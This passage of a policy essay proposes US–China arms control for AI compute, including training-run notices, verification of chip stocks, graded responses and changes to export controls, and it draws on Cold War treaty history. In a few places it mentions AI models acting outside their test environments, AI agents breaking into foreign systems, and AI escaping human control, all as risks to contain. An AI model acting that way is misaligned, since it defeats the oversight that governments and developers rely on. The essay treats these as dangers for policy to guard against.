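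Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, thought technology greatly favoured the attacker. The first country to deploy defences would gain a brief advantage, its rival would add missiles, and the result would be "an expensive cancelling-out of advantage". Worse, the rival might mistake the defences for preparation for a first strike. Rothenberg was more hopeful about defences if an agreement already limited missiles, because an attacker would then be less sure of success and could not build more missiles to compensate.

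Harold Demsetz, who commented on both papers, complained that each author had assumed an answer to the main question of whether technology favoured attack or defence. The treaty was worthwhile if Rothenberg was right, but if McGuire was right it left millions of people exposed for little benefit.

The American government never settled the question either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* traces the treaty back to President Lyndon Johnson, who was already paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes and did not want a race in missile defences as well. He feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States alone held back, so he and McNamara sought a joint limit with the Soviet Union. Johnson was leaving office by the time Moscow agreed to talk.

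Richard Nixon had promised voters that he would restore American superiority. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, believed that American strength in electronics, precision manufacturing and digital computing would eventually produce a far better missile defense system than anything the Soviets could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites around the country. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to ban missile defenses because they thought any deployment would upset the nuclear balance.

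Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, shared aims with both camps. In May 1969 he told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

Opposition in Congress then changed the Pentagon's position. Safeguard's first phase survived in the Senate that August only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a 50–50 tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for 12 sites, so they began to favour a strict limit that would hold the Soviets to the two sites Congress had authorised. Rogers and Smith also supported a strict limit, but because they thought the weapon was dangerous. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviets accepted the principle at once.

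Within months the Senate seemed willing to fund more sites if they defended missile fields, and the Pentagon regretted the offer. In 1971 it demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators later lowered the demand to two for one, while Moscow held out for equality. The Pentagon next proposed thousands of small interceptors around American missile silos, while still limiting the Soviets to one site at Moscow. By then Nixon and Kissinger had decided that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, which they later reduced to one.

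The Americans who wanted an advantage still kept a working site, the right to test some equipment, and the right to research exotic technologies without testing them. They also insisted on a clause that let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, though Smith's side and the Soviets thought it unnecessary. A total ban would have been easier to verify, because any test would have been a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep learning.

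Both camps could support the treaty because they expected different things from it. Those who thought missile defence inherently dangerous got immediate limits and hoped they would be permanent. Those who wanted an advantage expected the treaty to hold back Soviet defences until American technology and politics were ready. In the 1980s advocates of disarmament also supported the treaty, since neither country could make deep cuts in its missiles if the other was building defences against them.

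The Reagan administration tested the limits of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with its Strategic Defense Initiative, but missile defense technology was not ready. By the late 1990s many conservatives thought it was, and they worried about small arsenals in states such as North Korea. Bill Clinton's administration asked Russia to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. In December 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw.

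In terms of the expression, the treaty kept *D* high for both countries to hold *p* down, and it lowered *C* because neither built a nationwide system. The saving is the easiest of these effects to believe. The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the treaty reduced *p*, since the risk was probably small anyway. The treaty also only partly controlled the causes of crisis instability. According to Cameron, Schelling complained in 1985 that negotiators had kept arguing about numbers while both countries built faster and more accurate weapons, with more warheads for each target. Those improvements threatened the retaliatory forces that the treaty relied on.

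### A chip ban and a limit on hunting submarines

The AI Overwatch Act's ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China is nearly the opposite trade. It aims to lower American losses in a war, but it raises costs on both sides. Suppose the ban would cut American damage from $20 trillion to $19 trillion and cost the United States $10 billion a year. If *p* stays at 1%, the country breaks even, so if the ban raises *p* at all, the country is worse off.

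Suppose the ban raises China's wartime damage to $20.4 trillion and adds $20 billion a year for substitute chips. China is then better off only if the ban also lowers *p* below about 0.88%. The ban thus sacrifices the third purpose, reducing the costs of preparing for war, and China's share of the second, reducing wartime damage. It could count as mutual risk reduction only if it made war much less likely, and nobody can show that it would.

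Some people think that strength prevents war. A commentary in War on the Rocks on the American and Chinese build-up in Asia argues that arms races do not cause wars, and that every war after a build-up happened because the side attacked was weak. This is too sweeping, since Japan attacked the United States in 1941 even though the United States had far more industry. But the claim could still hold for Taiwan, and someone who thinks it does has a consistent case for the ban.

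A shared limit closer to the ABM Treaty would be an equal cap on the computing power that the two armed forces may use to hunt each other's missile submarines and mobile launchers. Each country would give up a chance to destroy enemy weapons before launch, so it might suffer more damage if war came. The opening example fits this case. Without the cap, each side might face a 1.2% chance each year of a war costing it $18 trillion, an expected loss of $216 billion a year. With the cap, it would face a 1% chance of a war costing it $20 trillion, an expected loss of $200 billion a year. Both would also save the money they would have spent on the search.

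The cap therefore gives up a country's ability to limit damage to itself in order to serve the first and third purposes. American officials would probably raise Laird's objection that their country would be limiting a technology in which it expects to win. They would have a point if AI could find nearly all of China's nuclear weapons and keep finding them. If it could find only most of them, the remaining weapons could still destroy American cities, and the AI would mainly make Beijing more willing to fire early in a crisis.

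### When advantage and lower risk go together

Both sides can gain even when one gets a lead. A single clause of an arms agreement usually involves both shared and conflicting interests. In the preface to a new edition of his book, Schelling (1980) recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former British defence minister. Strachey had known that enemies could share interests, but until he read the book he had thought these could be separated from their conflicting interests.

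Suppose war would cost the United States and China $20 trillion each and has an annual probability *p* of 1.2%, so each country's expected loss is $240 billion a year. An agreement lowers American damage to $19 trillion, raises Chinese damage to $21 trillion and reduces *p* to 1%. The expected annual loss falls to $190 billion for the United States and $210 billion for China. The United States has gained an advantage, and China is still better off than before. China would gain as long as *p* fell below about 1.14%. If *p* stayed at 1.2%, China's expected loss would rise to $252 billion, and it would have no reason to sign unless it received something else.

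The advantage must therefore not itself raise *p*. A lead in finding submarines threatens China's ability to retaliate, while a lead in weather forecasting, logistics or commercial AI need not. Two leads that look the same in a count of chips can have very different effects on the other side's willingness to wait in a crisis.

It also helps if the written terms are equal and the advantage comes from what each side can do within them. The Soviets refused to accept one ABM site for every four American ones, but they signed a treaty with equal numbers that let American research continue. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests above ground worked similarly. Cameron reports that McNamara told the Senate the ban could increase American superiority, because the United States was better at the underground tests that remained legal. The ban also eased a Soviet fear that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons.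 An equal cap on one military use of compute would likewise leave the much larger American cloud industry untouched.

Unequal terms are harder to agree on. Rothenberg thought that both sides might accept unequal cuts if the existing gap gave neither a decisive advantage, if they ended up at rough parity, and if the cuts were large. The stronger side would then lose little security and save a lot of money. A limit on total compute would restrict the United States far more than China, and many American officials believe that their lead could be decisive. As long as they believe this, Rothenberg's argument for accepting parity doesn't apply to them.

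Michael Intriligator, commenting on the same group of papers, put mutual interest first among his tests for a successful agreement. His other tests were explicit terms, political acceptability and an earlier tacit understanding. He predicted that freezes on a whole type of weapon would probably fail, but the ABM Treaty soon provided a counterexample. His demand for explicit terms has held up better. The treaty's negotiators had to define how powerful a search radar could be, because the same radar might serve air defence or missile defence. Operations per second would be an equally exact measure for a cluster of chips, but it would not show whether the cluster was being used to find submarines.

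Finally, the two governments may sign because they disagree about the future. Washington might accept a limit because it believes its research will keep it ahead, while Beijing accepts the same limit because it believes Huawei will catch up. Both could be safer in the meantime, but at least one would eventually prove wrong. The side that had pulled ahead might then decide, as the Bush administration did in 2001, that it no longer needed the agreement.

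Sullivan's doctrine of the largest possible lead rules out such a bargain, because a limit that binds the leader makes the lead smaller than it could be. But a government that wants a lead for a particular purpose, such as defending Taiwan or keeping its own missiles safe, can give up the parts of the lead that don't serve that purpose.

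## What a compute policy built on the three purposes would contain

A compute policy built on the three purposes would begin with steps that Washington can take alone, move on to notice of very large training runs, and end with shared limits. The order matters because arms control agreements tend to build on earlier ones. Lamberth and Scharre point out that American and Soviet agreements on long-range weapons led to further ones. Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the two countries also accepted inspections for medium-range missiles before long-range ones, where more was at stake. Many parts of this design come from published proposals, but the full sequence is an inference, since nobody seems to have proposed it for compute.

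American leaders have shown some openness to it. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) argues that neither country should race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers, although Sullivan was the official who had called for the largest possible lead. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post, quotes Trump as saying after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails".

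### Steps Washington can take alone

A unilateral step is an offer only if Beijing can see it and expects it to end unless China responds with a comparable step. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between states, which found that reciprocity was the key to compliance with the laws of war and that one side rarely showed restraint alone. A sensible offer would therefore expire after a set period, perhaps a year.

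The simplest candidate is a U.S. promise to keep AI agents out of the networks that carry China's nuclear orders. It would add to the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons and to the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described to CNBC, as the news site AsiaOne reported. The rule is all-or-nothing, as Schelling recommended for tacit limits, and China could make the same promise in return. Beijing could not confirm that the United States was complying, but finding a single agent in such a network would reveal a violation.

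Washington could also start telling Beijing when American AI agents accidentally break into Chinese systems, but it would first need to learn of these incidents itself. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents, followed by an agreed threshold for telling the other country. State laws in California and New York provide part of this, but their reports go to state officials.

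American agencies could publish methods for keeping an agent inside its test environment, for the same reason that Schelling thought a state might want its enemy to have equipment that prevents false alarms. Some safety methods also make a model more useful, so officials would have to choose which to release. Building clusters away from cities and separating military from civilian work would also belong in this stage, because neither needs China's consent.

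The remaining step, which requires no hardware, would be for the government to state which Chinese actions would lead it to relax particular chip controls. The current rules do not specify any such actions.

### Notice of very large training runs

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. A test launch can look like the start of an attack, but with notice, the other side knows what to expect. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it gave Washington some warning before firing a missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

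Notice of a training run could be almost as short. It might give the developer's name, the start date, the expected length and the approximate number of operations, and leave out the model's design, its training data and the exact site. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each rated at 1,000 trillion operations a second and working at 40% of that speed, reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 29 days. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report runs above that level to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress or the president would need to restore a similar requirement before the United States had this information to pass on.

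Announcing a training run would calm fewer immediate fears than announcing a missile launch. Satellites detect an unannounced launch within minutes, and the launch itself frightens people. An unannounced training run is not detected so quickly and does not cause such alarm, so a government that kept quiet might get away with it. The benefit of notice would come more slowly. If Chinese analysts saw a huge new data centre in Texas and already knew about a training run of matching size, they would have less reason to suspect a secret bid for dominance, and Chinese leaders would have less reason to consider sabotage.

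Notice could also do harm, because a saboteur could use it to learn when a valuable run is under way. Withholding the address reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Each announcement might also prompt a larger run in response, but this danger seems modest because companies already advertise their biggest clusters.

The threshold affects how reciprocal the exchange is. If it were 10<sup>27</sup> operations, most early notices would probably come from the American side, and Congress would ask why the United States was briefing a rival that had nothing to declare. A lower threshold would cover more Chinese runs and create more paperwork, though probably a manageable amount. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a China Focus student prize essay, counts perhaps two dozen frontier organisations across the two countries and suggests outside auditors could examine their runs above an agreed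 threshold.

### Graded responses and other Chinese proposals

Liu Chong has made a proposal that would fit well with such notices. He heads a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has links to China's Ministry of State Security. Shortly after the September summit, the Korean news agency Newspim described his ideas in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, based on a South China Morning Post report.

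Liu thinks AI is changing too fast for fixed red lines, and wants a system in which responses get stronger as the risk grows. The two countries would agree on how much autonomy is dangerous, which actions by a model count as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. They would not have to adopt the same industrial policy or share model weights. The system should survive even if competition over technology gets worse.

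Combined with notice of training runs, graded responses might look like this (the levels are an illustration, not Liu's own):

- a run above the threshold requires notice;
- if an agreed test shows that a model can break into well-defended networks without help, the developer restricts access to it and the governments share the result;
- if a model acts outside its test environment, the developer pauses training until it understands why;
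- if a model reaches critical systems in the other country, the governments use the incident channel and send the evidence they have agreed on.

Baker gives a similar example of a rule that would require training to stop once a model's ability to attack computer systems reached a set level on an objective test.

Governments can argue about which graded level applies, but anyone can recognise a breach of a complete ban. However, Schelling preferred simplicity for limits that governments had not discussed. Washington and Moscow negotiated several treaties with complicated rules, and Lamberth and Scharre think these succeeded partly because they had only two parties and covered what each side built in peacetime. Liu's system would have the same advantages, but the two sides would have to negotiate it explicitly.

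Other Chinese scholars see room for limited cooperation alongside rivalry. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), an article for *Foreign Policy*, argues that dialogue can't end strategic competition but can build technical confidence and keep it from causing a crisis. In *超越二元论* (2025), Qi Haotian of Peking University classifies interactions between countries over AI by how high the risk is and how easily people can identify it. He warns that governments that judge a risk differently won't be equally willing to cooperate. A notice scheme could narrow these differences if both governments used the same tests.

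Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao are more hawkish in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025). They argue that American military AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike and an arms race more likely, and they advise China to build up its own AI forces while promoting a global framework for AI arms. Schelling and Halperin would have recognised this combination of military build-up and arms control, but they would have applied the warning about pre-emption and arms races to both countries' forces.

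Official statements are less specific. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an organisation that campaigns for international limits, quotes Xi calling for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". According to jacquesthibs, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November that AI could threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) argues that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless work on superintelligence.

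China would probably accept shared tests sooner than foreign inspectors. The Singapore broadcaster CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies. Tsinghua University's security centre, Tsinghua CISS, also observes that mistrust has grown even as the two governments have come to agree that AI safety is a strategic issue.

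### Limits on total chips and limits on single runs

A shared limit could apply to each country's total stock of AI chips or to the computation in any single training run. The AI Frontiers commentary *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (April 2026) estimates that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China, weighting each chip by its effectiveness.

If both countries halved their stocks, the United States would go from 10 to 5 and China from 1 to 0.5, leaving the ratio at 10 to 1. The United States would give up ten times as much hardware, yet China might object more strongly, because it would have agreed to stay behind and might no longer have enough chips to train a leading model. A common ceiling of 3 would cut the American stock by 70% and let China triple its own. Halving applies the same percentage cut to both countries and the ceiling applies the same limit, but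 each rule gives one country an obvious reason to refuse.

A limit on total chips would reduce the number of AI programs each army could run in a war and stop some wasteful competition. But most American data centres serve paying customers and are not preparation for war, so a deep cut would mainly destroy civilian services in order to limit the smaller military share.

A limit on the size of single runs would leave most of that economy alone. With stocks of 10 and 1, the United States could still carry out ten times as many permitted runs and serve ten times as many customers. Both countries would give up the chance of a sudden leap from one enormous run, the prospect most likely to make a rival consider sabotage. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urges the governments to discuss the pace of frontier development, and a run limit is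 one form such an agreement could take.

The easiest limit to agree on would be somewhat higher than the largest training run either country has made. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that weapons can be easier to ban before armed forces rely on them, and the same is probably true of training runs that nobody has started.

A limit on the computation in a training run would weaken over time. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every year, after three years developers could stay within a fixed limit and train a model that once needed eight times as much computation. They could also get around the limit by training one model on another's output or by doing more of the computation after the main run. The treaty's limit would therefore have to cover all the computation used to make a model, including a share of what was used for the models it learned from, and negotiators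 would have to revise the limit regularly.

Poison gas shows the danger of a narrow definition. Before the First World War, states had banned only gas released by projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowable.

A limit on training runs would not stop armies from using finished models. An agreement would need separate limits on the most dangerous military uses, such as hunting for missile submarines and mobile launchers.

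### Target ratios and the interwar naval ratios

AI Frontiers instead suggests a target ratio that would keep the United States ahead of China by about 8 or 9 to 1. Washington would allow exports of chips that match those Chinese companies already make in quantity, but would cap the number sold. Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter rule that permits sales only while the ratio is at least 10 to 1.

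If the American stock is 10 and China's is 1, a ratio of 9 to 1 would allow China about 1.11 and a ratio of 8 to 1 would allow 1.25. China could therefore import between 0.11 and 0.25, minus whatever its own factories added. Moolenaar's rule would allow no imports if the present ratio is exactly 10 to 1. The estimate of that ratio runs from 9 to 12, so nobody can tell whether his condition is met today.

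Estimates of China's AI chip supply differ widely, though better data might narrow the range. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. Analysts also disagree about how many chips are smuggled in. AI Frontiers acknowledges this difficulty and argues that officials must decide whether they are more worried about selling too many chips or too few.

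The naval treaty of 1922 also set ratios, but it put a ceiling on every signatory. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and similar vessels each, and Japan 315,000. The Americans scrapped some ships and cancelled others under construction, and Japan gained the promise about Pacific bases. Under a target ratio for chips, China would promise nothing and the United States would accept no ceiling. If the American stock grew from 10 to 40, a ratio of 8 to 1 would let China grow to 5, so neither country would save anything. The ratio serves advantage, and AI Frontiers claims no other purpose for it.

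Withholding sales would also be Washington's only way to enforce its ratio. If Chinese factories brought China's stock to 2 without American help, the ratio would be 5 to 1, and stopping exports would not restore it.

The later history of the naval limits is a warning for any negotiated ratio on chips. Competition moved to cruisers, because the 1922 treaty limited their size but not their number. Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio, Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. China would find a ratio of ten to one much harder to accept than Japan found ten to six. A ratio could still count as arms control if both countries accepted ceilings and China received something it valued in return, but it would be the agreement to attempt last.

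### Verification step by step

Verification matters most when each government would hold back if it were sure the other would. Katzke and Futerman (2024) think in *The Manhattan Trap* that this is true of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, racing together at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. It should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, and verification can raise that estimate. If racing alone were worth 5, a government would do better to race whatever it expected its rival to do, unless the rival could discover the attempt in time to stop it or catch up.

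**Chip records.** Each country declares how many advanced chips it has, with their serial numbers and locations, and the other checks that the totals add up. Suppose a country starts the year with 1,000,000 chips, makes 400,000, imports 100,000 and retires 150,000. It should end the year with 1,350,000. If it declares only 1,250,000, the missing 100,000 could perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about 290 days at the speed assumed earlier. Factory output is the hardest figure to confirm. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in each other's country, and inspectors could watch a chip factory the same way.

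Congress may require exported chips to answer timed signals that check their location. The same signals could test a treaty declaration, if Chinese-made chips and chips kept in the United States answered them too. A chip that is switched off or disconnected will not reply, so the treaty would have to provide for an inquiry or a visit whenever one doesn't answer.

**Power and satellite observation.** Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Finishing a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations within a year takes about 80,000 chips of the kind described above. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they need about 110 megawatts, which usually means new power lines and a large substation that satellites can photograph. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> needs only 11 megawatts and could be inside an ordinary factory. Outside observation therefore works better for checking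 a high limit than a low one, and it can't show what the chips are doing.

**Inspection.** Inspectors visit declared sites and compare serial numbers with the records. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 2% of a site's chips were missing or false, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Inspectors also need the right to visit undeclared sites. Baker found that the early system for checking civilian nuclear programmes concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and that Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons despite inspections.

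A limit on total chips needs only the checks above. A limit on single training runs would be easier to negotiate but harder to verify, because it also needs evidence of what the chips did. Yonadav Shavit, whose work Baker draws on, proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Developers would later show inspectors training records that match the fingerprints. The method might protect trade secrets, but it needs more research.

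Baker is cautiously optimistic about verification. The strongest verification systems for nuclear treaties had no known major failures, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. He estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as inspecting nuclear facilities, or less. He recommends building a limited system early, so that governments can expand it quickly if they later decide they need a larger one.

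### What inspection gives away

Inspection also carries a security risk, which Baker's estimate of money and interruptions does not include. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, argue that monitoring reassures one side but "might also reveal vulnerabilities that could be exploited" in an arms race or a war. A deal requires enough access to reassure the inspecting state without revealing too much about the other side's vulnerabilities, and sometimes no such level of access exists.

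Suppose Washington will sign only if it has an 80% chance of catching a violation, while Beijing will accept a loss of at most 10 units from exposed secrets. Satellites offer a 30% chance of detection with a loss of 1 unit, counting chips offers 60% with a loss of 4, and full access to the computers offers 90% with a loss of 15. None of these satisfies both governments. A sealed device that reported only whether a run had exceeded the compute limit would make a deal possible if it offered an 85% chance of detection with a loss of 6. Better technology for checking compliance can therefore help more than better relations.

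Governments have good reason to worry about inspectors. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. At a data centre, a dishonest inspector could look for ways to steal a model, interrupt the site's power supply or identify military customers.

If China declared its chips honestly, the records would show how many were smuggled and how poorly its factories were doing. Washington could use both facts to tighten export controls, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty for declared chips and a ban on using the records for enforcement, both of which Congress would dislike.

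The American side would worry more about its companies' methods and customers. But some secrets are less valuable than they look. When the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, satellites had already found most of them. Large data centres are similarly visible, so declaring them reveals little. Declaring small military sites might reveal a lot, so the early stages should cover large commercial clusters.

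### Which export controls would stay, change or be offered

Washington should first offer the measures that are easiest to reverse. A cloud company can end a rental in a day, and a chip loses most of its value within several years, but a chipmaking machine keeps producing chips long after relations worsen.

| Measure | Place in the policy | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on sales to the Chinese armed forces and their suppliers | Stay | None; a shared limit would not make these buyers civilian |
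| Controls on chipmaking tools | Stay for now | Eased only after shared limits have worked for several years |
| Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Stay at first, then offered | Chinese factories accept counting at the gate |
| Remote-access rule | Changes | Chinese companies may rent above the limit if they give notice of runs and accept checks |
| H200 rule | Changes | The number of licences depends on declared chip records, not American purchases |
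| Ban on Blackwell-class chips | Offered in stages | China accepts a verified limit that also binds the United States |
| Location checks under the Chip Security Act | Change if Congress passes them | The two countries exchange results for large clusters |
| Match Act | Held back | Washington can return to it if talks fail |

The change to the remote-access rule is the most useful, because another company already supervises a rented cluster. The provider can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, though not always why. The rule's one possible benefit in a war was to keep large Chinese workloads out of third countries, so licences should favour sites where an attack would not draw in a neutral state.

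Access to Blackwell-class chips is the strongest incentive Washington can offer China, but it may grant that access without getting anything in return. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November that China might be able to buy the chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He attached no military condition. If the AI Overwatch Act banned these sales without exception, a president could not offer to lift the ban in exchange for an agreement. A clause allowing sales under a verified agreement, after a review by Congress, would let a president make that offer.

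Beijing might not believe the offer. Scholars at Fudan University read the conditional approvals of chip sales as a compromise between American interests rather than a softening of policy toward China. The midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers, also reduced Trump's ability to deliver what he promises. Any relaxation of controls in exchange for restraint therefore needs to happen in small steps, with each side delivering something before the next step begins.

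China also has things to trade. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Exchanging those minerals for chips would be a trade deal rather than arms control, so American negotiators would have to ask for notices, inspections or military limits instead, even when a mineral deal was quicker and more popular.

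### Dodge and Hochberg's objections

The strongest recent case against such a policy is Dodge and Hochberg (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They rely on Gray's argument that political conflict makes meaningful limits impossible, but add objections specific to AI. (They state that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the middle part of the article, with their editing.)

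Critics call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap, because AI is a general-purpose capability. This objection is largely right about a limit on total chips. Lamberth and Scharre also see AI as general-purpose, comparing it to electricity, but they think states could prohibit some military uses. The ban on blinding lasers is a useful model because it prohibits lasers designed to blind people without limiting a laser's power. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would be separate from the economy. That seems doubtful if companies reach superintelligence by improving the models they already sell. Limits on particular uses therefore answer the objection better than limits on training runs do.

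Dodge and Hochberg also argue that nobody can inspect how a country uses AI. The same model can write a legal brief and then help with a phishing attack, with no change that an inspector could see. This is a serious problem for finished models, and a reason to choose limits that can't be broken without leaving traces in a network or on a weapon. The argument is weaker for very large training runs, because they need thousands of chips in known kinds of buildings for weeks.

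Their own alternative also depends on knowing where chips are. They want Washington to deny China hardware, cloud access and software, but they report that smugglers allegedly moved servers through Singapore and that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought restricted chips through cloud services. If the United States can't find chips well enough to verify a treaty, it will struggle to enforce an embargo. They could reply that an embargo with leaks still slows China, while a treaty that misses one decisive violation may be worse than no treaty. That is a good reason to keep early limits modest enough that no single violation would be decisive.

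Dodge and Hochberg expect American companies to obey a treaty because courts enforce it, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies don't. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. The asymmetry is real, and Lamberth and Scharre mention that democratic institutions can keep a government complying even after its opponent has broken the rules. One remedy is for the limits to lapse every year unless both governments certify that they are satisfied. Dodge and Hochberg themselves write that the other powers knew about Germany's violations and lacked the will to respond, so Versailles does not show that inspection is useless.

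The American lead would also provide some protection against cheating. Suppose China secretly used a tenth of its stock, or 0.1 units, for ten months on an illegal run. A tenth of the American stock, or 1 unit, could do the same computation in one month. Cheating is less tempting when the other side can catch up that fast, provided it finds out in time. This is a reason to let the United States keep a larger stock while both countries accept the same limit on runs.

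Their last objection is that China is behind, so slowing everyone down helps it. This objection is strongest against a limit on training runs, which the leader would reach first. Setting the limit above today's largest runs would delay that effect but not prevent it. Requiring notice or banning certain military uses would hardly help China catch up. Racing also helps the follower. Dodge and Hochberg believe that DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the output of Western models. If so, each American advance also gives Chinese companies something to copy.

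Chinese commentators, in turn, say a slowdown would favor the United States. When American AI leaders called for a slower pace in September, a China Daily editorial called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times said the aim was to curb China's AI development, according to CNA. Those editorials attacked a plan that left China out, so they don't show how Beijing would judge a joint one. But a slowdown cannot give each country an advantage over the other, so at least one set of critics must be wrong.

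Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on key AI supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, and they conclude that Washington should use that hold to deny China as much as possible. The same estimates are a reason to bargain soon. If the half-life is five years, only a quarter of the leverage will remain after ten, and an offer to lift a chip ban will be worth little once China can make equivalent chips itself.
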